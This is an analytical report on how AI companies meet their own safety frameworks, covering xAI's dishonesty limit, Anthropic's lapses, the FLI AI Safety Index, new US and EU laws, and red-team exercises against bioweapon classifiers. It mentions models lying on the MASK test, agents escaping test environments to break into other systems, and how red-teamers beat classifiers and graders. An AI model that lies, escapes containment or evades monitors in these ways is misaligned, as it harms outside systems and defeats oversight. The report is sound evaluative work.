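xAI did publish later cards on time or nearly so, and one of them showed a more substantive problem. In August 2025 the company adopted a framework with a numerical limit on dishonesty: a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie. Grok 4 had scored 43%. A week later xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming, with a rate of 71.9%. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the company did not directly acknowledge that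 it had exceeded its limit. It explained in the model's card that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and that it did not expect many people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

The explanation may be right about misuse. It is weaker for loss of control, the risk the dishonesty limit was meant to address, because a coding agent acts on real computer systems with little supervision. A limit also does little to constrain a company that can excuse a breach in the same document that reports it.

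### What Anthropic disclosed about itself

Outsiders noticed the missing documents, but most of what anyone knows about Anthropic's lapses comes from Anthropic. When it replaced its first policy in October 2024, it listed four ways it had fallen short. Three were the late round of evaluations, the outdated tests it had swapped for others and the safety margin it could not reliably provide. The fourth was that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One such technique is best-of-N, in which testers let the model attempt a task several times and count its best answer. Another is chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask it to reason step by step before it answers.

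This last lapse deserves more attention than the three-day delay, because an ordinary user with a little persistence might get more out of a model than such a test did. Anthropic thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely and that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It may well have been right, given how limited the models of 2024 were, but it was assessing its own compliance.

A larger lapse came to light in August 2026. Anthropic had first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company disclosed in its *Risk Report* that those classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. The eleven-month gap began with the same release for which Anthropic announced its heightened safeguards. Contractors are easier to identify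 than anonymous customers, and the chance that any of them wanted a biological weapon was presumably small. Still, the safeguard depended on nobody finding the gap, and METR's original account of these policies made no exception for insiders.

Anthropic has also built channels for its staff to report possible breaches. A policy published in March 2026 expanded those channels and let employees make informal inquiries about potential violations. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this makes breaches less common, because better reporting also reveals more of them. For the same reason, a count of known lapses would make Anthropic look worse than a company that kept no records.

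### The AI Safety Index

The most systematic attempt to grade conduct across the industry comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gather evidence on each company from system cards, research papers, policies and news reports, and send the companies a survey to fill the gaps. They sort the evidence under indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. One indicator is whether outside experts had meaningful access to a model before its release. A panel of independent experts then grades each company from A+ to F in each domain.

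The panellists grade each company against absolute standards, not against the other companies, and decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Not every panellist grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averages them within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall grade.

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used 35 indicators and eight panellists, and covered evidence up to 8 November. The table compares its overall grades with those of the summer 2025 edition, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI lead new AI safety index*, and those of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July.

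| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | F | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
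| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

In the winter edition, no company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The findings on outside testing are more relevant to compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged that they restrict what external evaluators may publish before a model's release, and Google DeepMind said that it pays its evaluators. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai let evaluators publish their results without censorship. The outside testers cited in system cards have therefore often worked on terms that the company set.

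The 2026 edition added Mistral, the leading European developer, and two indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. The panel shrank to seven members. The edition's main finding about commitments was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as a model neared a danger threshold. Panellists complained of a "moving goalpost". They also asked OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

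Small changes in the grades mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C on a drop of 0.03 points, while two panellists left, one joined and the indicators changed. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition that criticised it for giving up its commitment to pause. The panel may have thought that the new risk reports and provisions for outside review outweighed that loss, but the grade alone does not show that the company dropped its strongest promise.

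Some of the scoring also rewards openness and cooperation with the institute more than safe conduct. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one records whether a company answered the institute's survey and another whether it endorsed the institute's statement on superintelligence. Meta, whose grade rose in 2026, had started to answer the survey, while xAI, whose grade fell, had stopped. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which releases open-weight models, told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach. This is a fair point about monitoring, but it doesn't explain why such a developer could not publish a safety framework or test its models before release.

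The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It cannot assess at all how well companies protect their weights. Anthropic's missing classifiers, for example, had been off for about six months when the panel gave the company the top grade in the winter edition. The panel still did not know about the gap when it completed the next edition, because it received its evidence in June 2026 and Anthropic disclosed the gap in August. Finding it would have required access to the company's systems, which no amount of expertise on the panel could replace.

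### From promises to legal duties

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the July index as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a lasting replacement. By then, governments had begun to turn parts of that system into law. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York.

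The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers only the most capable models, those that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. By the time it puts a model on the market, it must also give the office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It must report serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the kind of harm. The public sees much less, because companies need to publish only summaries, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Meta and the three Chinese companies to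 sign.

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a frontier model must publish a framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on it, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role outside evaluators played. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the law protects employees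 who report dangers. No official approves the framework, but the state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks it for up to $1 million per violation.

Some of the arguments companies made in 2025 would be harder to make under this law. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so OpenAI could not exempt a model just because it had a better one. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been three weeks late under the law. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company might claim this exemption for an "experimental" release, but the claim would be hard to defend if the model were offered free to the whole public.

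The main weakness is that the company writes the text that the state enforces. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Precise promises now carry a legal risk that vague ones do not, so the law may discourage the specific commitments that Stelling and colleagues found lacking. xAI (2025) updated its framework two days before SB 53 took effect and declared in the opening lines that it complied. The attorney general could act on this self-declaration if it proved materially false, but someone would first have to discover that it was false.

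New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers above the same revenue threshold. It will require them to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The law also sets up an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers.

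These fines are small for the companies they cover. One million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that either state covers, and a far smaller share for Google or OpenAI. The European maximum would be at least fifteen times as large, even for that smallest developer. A lawsuit could still hurt a company more than the fine, because it could make the company's internal records public.

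Illinois's law, SB 315, goes furthest on verification. It resembles the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027, but from 2028 it requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. No earlier state law required this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits address the gap that Bengio and colleagues described. An auditor who can inspect a company's systems might notice that a classifier is not running on some of the traffic, which a panel reading system cards could not. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors may see and whether they can report problems without losing the contract.

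### Enforcement so far

The new powers have hardly been used. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the order was an export-control directive that cited national security. It did not depend on whether Anthropic had followed its own framework, and the government lifted its restrictions at the end of the month.

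The first big test of the European rules concerns Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

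The break-ins are undisputed because the companies reported them, but whether they breached the AI Act is unsettled. The Commission has announced no finding against either company. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could examine how a company protects a model it sells in Europe, but would have little power over tests done before the model is sold, even when those tests damage other people's systems.

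## Company release reports: the first models deployed under heightened safeguards

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released at least one model under the stronger safeguards that their frameworks reserve for dangerous abilities. None of the three had concluded that its model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. The documents published with these releases are the best public evidence on link 2, whether a company acts on a worrying test result, and they describe the safeguards in far more detail than the frameworks do.

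### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

The threshold at issue was CBRN-3, which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with a basic technical background. The policy does not say what to compare this help with, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models compares it with the tools available in 2023. The testers concentrated on biology and on whether a model could guide someone through a long series of difficult steps. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own. For nuclear and radiological risks it relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only high-level results.

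Most of the biological tests were rule-out tests, in which a model that does badly probably lacks an ability it would need to be dangerous. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. The model must succeed consistently, and the tests usually require trials with human participants, so they are slower and harder to run. The table gives some of the results that Anthropic compared with a numerical cutoff.

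| Test | Anthropic's lines | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: scores with the model divided by scores without it | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant extra risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 0.50; ruled in above 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concerning from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

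These lines alone did not settle the matter. Opus 4 stayed within the acceptable range in the planning trial and far below the line on the knowledge questions, but it exceeded the rule-in line on one virology task. Sonnet 4 exceeded no such line, but both its virology scores fell in a middle zone where Anthropic's rules call for further evaluation. Anthropic distinguished between the models by weighing all the test results together with the opinions of biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte. After three days of red-teaming, the specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the path to a weapon. They found Sonnet 4's improvements too small to increase harm.

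The planning trial had only eight to ten people in each group, too few to be decisive. Anthropic considered Opus 4's 2.53-fold improvement too close to the lower threshold of 2.8 to rule out the danger. The upper threshold was impossible to reach, because people without a model averaged 25% of the marks and even a perfect score in the other group would have been only a fourfold improvement.

Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but did not announce that it had. This changes the burden of proof, because the company applies the safeguards unless its tests show that the model is clearly safe without them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) justifies this approach on the practical grounds that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A company that waited for proof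 would have to hold the model back during long trials or release it with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

It is less clear whether Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. According to Anthropic's summary, its policy requires the higher standard if a model has reached a threshold or if the company has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. On that reading, ASL-3 became compulsory once the tests came back inconclusive. But Anthropic also called the step precautionary, said it did not know whether the model needed ASL-3, and reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed the model did not need them.

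Anthropic's "could not rule out" conclusion is also weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical mistake, and the Deloitte specialists found that both models made errors that would have prevented many people from succeeding.

After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet found them necessary, because it wanted to practise before they became essential. The test results for Opus 4 therefore confirmed a decision the company had largely made already. Their clearest effect may have been to exempt Sonnet 4 from the stronger protections.

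Soon after the release, Epoch AI examined whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The evaluations are stronger evidence for caution about Opus 4 than for clearing Sonnet 4. Anthropic acknowledged that the Sonnet 4 planning trial had used an earlier, probably less capable version of the model. It planned more testing but did not expect the outcome to change.

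### ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first product OpenAI treated as High capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose a precautionary approach.

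The test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions. On another test, about mistakes in published laboratory protocols, it did better than the other models but worse than the median expert with a doctorate. It did best on questions whose answers were scattered across obscure publications. It correctly answered four of ten such questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts rated its biological knowledge close to their own, but they found wrong details that could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work.

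OpenAI justified the decision by pointing to a series of small improvements. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and each new one looked only slightly better than the last. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see an improvement large enough to act on. This is a good argument, and it is consistent with the fixed 2021 baseline in OpenAI's framework.

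OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, also treated gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers, as High. SecureBio tested this model with its safety training removed and found it about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. So either o3 had also needed the stronger safeguards or gpt-5-thinking did not need them. A company that doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies can reasonably add safeguards as a precaution, but its choice of when to start is partly arbitrary. In the same tests, xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier without a system card, scored about as high as gpt-5-thinking on three of four benchmarks.

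Google DeepMind has an extra stage in its process, an alert threshold in its early-warning tests that is set below the critical capability level so that the company has time to respond. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that tests several hypotheses in parallel, differed so much from earlier versions that Google DeepMind ran its full set of evaluations. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for weapons.

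The alert was based mainly on the judgement of fifteen experts, eight from the company and seven from outside. They estimated that the model gave substantial help beyond what web searches provide in some parts of an attack. Other outside testers found inaccuracies in its answers that only an expert would notice. Google DeepMind said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and released it with additional safeguards in the meantime.

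### How Anthropic's safeguards work

All three companies expected that an attacker without expertise would need a model's help many times, over weeks or months, to make a biological weapon. They therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. A trick that extracts one answer is of little use to someone who needs dozens, and a long series of suspicious questions gives the company more chances to notice. Anthropic admits that this assumption could be wrong, because someone might quickly get a good plan from the model and carry it out without further help. In that case, monitoring that takes days to find a problem would come too late.

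Anthropic's main safeguard is a pair of classifiers, one that checks what the user writes and one that checks what the model answers. To build them, the company first wrote a list, which it calls a constitution, that sorts uses of the model into those that are forbidden, those that may be legitimate but relate to the threats Anthropic worries about, and those that are clearly fine. It then had a language model write many synthetic requests and answers of each kind, and trained the classifiers on them. When the company changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for data from real attackers.

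The new safeguards are narrow in scope. The CBRN-3 threshold covers four types of weapon, but the classifiers at first covered only biological ones. They were also not meant to stop people from looking up single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. The safeguards therefore had little effect on general safety scores. In a broad test of clearly harmful requests, Opus 4 responded harmlessly 98.4% of the time without the new safeguards and 98.8% with them, although they blocked every harmful answer about biology in that test.

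Because the classifiers have to check each conversation as it happens, they need to be quick and cheap. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the production versions are smaller than those in the company's earlier research, and that it aimed to block fewer harmless requests. It warned that they might therefore be less robust. Several slower measures are meant to catch what gets past them:

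- **Offline monitoring.** This uses more powerful classifiers, which also help the company estimate how often the guards fail or block harmless requests.
- **Bug bounty.** Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and pays more if the jailbreak works on more questions and extracts better answers. It calculated that a skilled red-teamer who took 50 hours to find one could earn $520 an hour.
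- **Threat intelligence.** Contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and for stolen login credentials belonging to customers with exemptions.
- **Rapid response.** When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, a language model writes many variations of it, and the company trains a new classifier on them.

Anthropic tested the rapid response method on records of past attacks. Training on variations of the earlier attacks cut the success rate of the later ones from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took less than an hour to create and another hour or two to evaluate, though deploying it could take days. However, the classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9%.

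Some researchers need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic can exempt an organisation from particular classifiers after manually checking that it is legitimate, has adequate security and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor the organisation's use and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on. The exemptions make it easier to keep the classifiers strict for everyone else, but they also give attackers a reason to steal an exempt customer's credentials.

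### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also began with a written classification and has published its three main categories. The first is help with weaponisation, such as evading the checks companies make on synthetic DNA orders, which has hardly any legitimate use. The second, "high risk dual use", covers any practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent. The third, "low risk dual use", covers general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work. Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* compares the three to red, yellow and green traffic lights.

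OpenAI trained the model itself to refuse every request for help with weaponisation and never to give detailed, practical help with dual-use biology. For GPT-5 it added a method called safe completions, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can without giving a dangerous answer. Older models mostly either helped or refused, depending on what the user seemed to intend. A model trained with the new method can often give a general explanation where an older one would have refused. This suits biology because a student and a terrorist may ask the same question.

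Two further models check the traffic. A fast classifier flags content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then categorises the flagged content and determines whether the user may see it. The checks cover the user's messages, the deployed model's use of external tools and its final answer. This arrangement saves money because the more expensive reasoning model runs only on flagged content, but any biology content the classifier misses never reaches the reasoning model.

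OpenAI published results for each layer of ChatGPT agent's safeguards. The model's training alone produced a safe answer 88% of the time on difficult prompts written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates. The topic classifier recognised 96% of biological content. The reasoning monitor caught 84% of the content it should have blocked in a deliberately hard set of examples, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. That set included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor, so these figures do not show how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI used the same two monitors for GPT-5 and republished their results without retesting them separately, although red-teamers did attack the new system as a whole.

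The last layer is account enforcement. Automated systems flag users who seem to be trying to create a biological threat, and specialists review the cases. OpenAI can ban the user, look for other accounts belonging to the same person and, in extreme cases, inform the police. Enforcement can deter people whom a blocked answer would not, because an attacker who needs weeks of help has to avoid detection the whole time.

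Enforcement was harder for GPT-5 because OpenAI also offered it through its API, which lets developers build a model into their own products. OpenAI may see only the developer's account, so it must work out whether the developer or one of the developer's customers is asking the dangerous questions. It introduced an optional "safety identifier" that developers can use to tell their users apart, and said it might cut off developers who declined to use it after repeated harmful requests. OpenAI can also hold back an answer until the monitor has finished checking it. Under some business customers' contracts, OpenAI keeps no record of their conversations. It still screens these conversations as they happen, but cannot review them later when it discovers a new kind of attack.

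### One borderline question in both systems

Suppose a graduate student working on a vaccine asks why a virus is growing poorly in her cell cultures and how she could get more of it. Scientists often ask questions like this, but someone producing a virus as a weapon might need the same answer.

At OpenAI, the topic classifier would label the question as biology and pass it to the reasoning monitor. Practical help with growing a virus counts as high-risk dual use, so the model should describe what affects viral growth only in general terms, without details she could use in the laboratory. The monitor would allow a general answer but should block a detailed protocol if the model gave one. One question would probably have no further consequences, but persistent attempts to extract the details could lead to a human reviewing her account.

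At Anthropic, the outcome depends more on which virus she is working with. The classifiers should let her question through if it is far from the threats they target, and she may then get a full and practical answer. If it is close to one of those threats, they may block the exchange. The offline monitor might later identify the block as a mistake, which would help the company correct the classifier but wouldn't get her an answer that day. Since Anthropic keeps its threat models secret, she could not know in advance whether her question would be blocked.

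OpenAI's system limits the level of detail across a broad area of biology, while Anthropic's blocks a narrower area. OpenAI's approach depends less on guessing the right threats, but it inconveniences more scientists.

Vetted access should solve the student's problem at both companies if her university qualifies. Anthropic could exempt the university from some of its classifiers. OpenAI was building a special access programme for life science research when it released GPT-5. It would give approved users detailed answers to dual-use questions but still block help with weaponisation.

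### Protecting the weights

ASL-3 also includes a security standard against theft of the model's weights, for which Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved software, and changes to important code need additional review. About 5.2% of the staff worked on security or related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range expected under the standard.

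Anthropic also limits how much data can leave the systems where it stores model weights, a control it considers more unusual. Because the weights are very large files, the limit slows down anyone trying to steal them. If they took up one terabyte, for example, and only ten gigabytes a day could leave unnoticed, a thief would need 100 days to copy them all. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary, but expected them to become strict enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker already inside its systems.

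The standard is meant to stop criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. After the revision of 14 May, it excludes sophisticated insiders, a category that includes any employee who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The two-person rule should make theft harder for these employees too, but Anthropic did not have to show that it could stop them to meet its standard.

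OpenAI describes its security only in general terms, mentioning measures such as access controls, limits on outgoing data and programmes against insider threats. Google DeepMind says its security for Deep Think matches level 2 of RAND's five-level scale, as its framework requires for a model at this critical capability level. Readers can look up RAND's definition of level 2, but that doesn't let them check whether the company meets it.

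### What the release reports can show

The reports show that thresholds changed how companies released their models. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are the best example because Anthropic released both on the same day with different protections. The protections used extra computing power, blocked some legitimate work and required staff to vet customers and review accounts. A company that cared only about appearances could have looked careful without taking on all of these burdens.

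However, all the models came out with their safeguards ready, so none of these releases tested the stronger promise to hold a model back until its safeguards were ready. The reports cannot show what a company would do if its classifiers did not yet work and a competitor were ahead.

Each developer judges for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. At Anthropic, one internal team tests the model and another criticises its findings, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. OpenAI relies on its internal Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind on its Responsibility and Safety Council. The companies also interpret the standards they wrote. Anthropic's policy required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which it took to mean identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting "significant obstacles" in their way. Under this reading,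 effective jailbreaks could be publicly available some of the time. That is reasonable, since no safeguard is perfect, but Anthropic acknowledged that other readings would be stricter. A company that can choose between several reasonable readings of its own promise is more likely to conclude that it has kept it.

Much of the evidence is missing from the public versions. Anthropic redacted its safeguards report and keeps the details of its threat models internal. OpenAI's system cards summarise a confidential report. Google DeepMind refers to an internal safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards address the risks, but its model card omits how the filters work and any results from attacks on them. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a precise account of which steps the companies consider most important would help an attacker. But it prevents readers from judging whether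 a company has prepared for the right threats. Showing the full material to a few trusted outsiders can partly solve this. Anthropic says it shares its complete weapons assessment with its outside testing partners, and OpenAI let the UK's AISI see its content policy and the reasoning of its monitors.

A report also describes the safeguards a company intended to run, which may differ from those it ran. In its safeguards report, Anthropic promised to test regularly whether its protections worked consistently across its products, but classifiers were missing from its contractors' conversations for eleven months.

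### Cyber capability in 2026

The first heightened safeguards covered biology because the companies thought their models were still below the corresponding thresholds for cyberattacks. In August 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5 did not reach the High level for cyber capability. Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) described the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. These safeguards built on the ones for GPT-5.3 Codex, a more specialised programming model.

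Borderline cases are more common in cybersecurity. Few people need to grow a dangerous virus, but programmers look for security flaws every day, and they often have to show that an attack works before they can fix the flaw. A filter as broad as OpenAI's biology monitor would obstruct much defensive work. Vetted access therefore has to serve many more people than in biology, and a company that checks them less thoroughly to keep up with demand will let in more attackers.

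Google DeepMind's models have been at the alert stage for cyber capability since Gemini 2.5 Pro. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. An alert gives the company time to prepare, but when successive models all trigger it, outsiders learn little about how close the models are to being dangerous.

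Anthropic has moved away from the kind of decision it made about Opus 4. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the policy it adopted in February 2026, according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of that model's system card. The new process puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on overall risk. If a new model is significantly more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic must explain how it changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. This avoids forcing unclear results into a yes or no, but outsiders will find it harder to tell which result should have led to stronger safeguards.

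## Controlled attacks on safeguards: what red-team exercises measured

Release reports describe a company's safeguards, but the most direct way to test whether those safeguards resist attackers (link 3) is to attack them. In 2025 Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break its classifiers, and government specialists in Britain and the United States spent months probing Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. The best safeguards were much harder to break than those of 2024, but skilled attackers still broke them.

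### How an exercise is built

A red-team exercise starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack and what they would need. For weapons, the attacker is usually someone without expertise who needs a model's help many times. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argued in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this attacker needs detailed answers, which must also be reliable because a novice can't check them.

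The organisers then choose a set of forbidden questions. Anthropic's first large exercise used ten about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, picked so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. The choice of questions greatly affects how strong the classifiers appear. Participants submitted only four reports with a passing answer to the hardest question, but more than 30 with a passing answer to the easiest.

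A red-team exercise also needs a rule for what counts as an answer. Anthropic put each question to an unguarded model, one without safety training, and made a rubric of the details that recurred in its answers. Another model then checked how many of those details a red-teamer had extracted. In the first exercise, an answer passed if it scored at least half of the unguarded model's average. In Anthropic's later public challenge, the share of that average needed to pass varied by question. The pass mark was 4 points both on a question where the unguarded model averaged 9.6 and on one where it averaged 4.4.

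Red-teamers may have only the access an ordinary customer has, or they may also see design documents, the classifiers' scores and a copy of the model without safeguards. Greater access helps them find flaws faster, but it makes the time they take a poorer guide to how long an outsider would need. The measured failure rate also depends on the number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten tries. If each try were independent, a single try would succeed about 7% of the time, so the same model could have a published failure rate of 7% or 50%.

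After an exercise, the developer usually fixes the flaws found and may invite the testers back. If nobody attacks the system again after the last fix, outsiders learn that the known flaws have been fixed, but not how hard it would be to find another.

### The invited programme and the public challenge

Anthropic ran its first large exercise through HackerOne, a bug-bounty company. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. For two months they attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by prototype classifiers, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The widely quoted "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports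 and may be too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when Sharma and colleagues required only half the detail the unguarded model gave. Nine answered more than six by that standard. When they required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports combined. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it succeeded because a software error kept sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. Testing a classifier on its own would not reveal this kind of failure.

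The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had counted only universal jailbreaks, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend their focus on universal jailbreaks with a simplified model of a long technical project. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, in line with their most successful red-teamer, and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless, the attacker would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of getting through 20 steps.

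But this calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that the attacker has no other source of answers. Someone blocked on four of ten questions could look for the answers in a textbook or ask another company's model. Willison's point is therefore stronger than the calculation implies, at least where the blocked steps are not the hardest ones.

The classifiers may also have done better than the scores showed. Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the marking more than in the classifiers, for example with very long answers that gained points for their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

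In February 2025 Anthropic opened a similar challenge to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports more than 300,000 conversations over roughly 3,700 hours. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got past all eight, taking 50 hours on average and at least 33 hours each.

The classifiers withstood attacks for the first five of the contest's seven days, but Anthropic had offered no cash prizes until the third day. It later judged that one of the four winners had found a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. The other two had gotten answers to every question, but not with a single method that met the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

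Contest participants had some advantages that a criminal would not have. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on its real service it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them. The grader mistakenly refused to mark about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed only 0.26% of the outcomes.

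### Whether the results carry over to deployed classifiers

The prototype in the invited programme was impractical because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a version focused on chemical weapons that used less computing power. It increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

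The most impressive of these results come from different versions of the system, so no single version achieved them all. People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, but the version with few refusals had faced only automated attacks in that study. An automated test can show that a classifier recognises many known kinds of attack, but not whether it would stop people who change their attacks when one fails.

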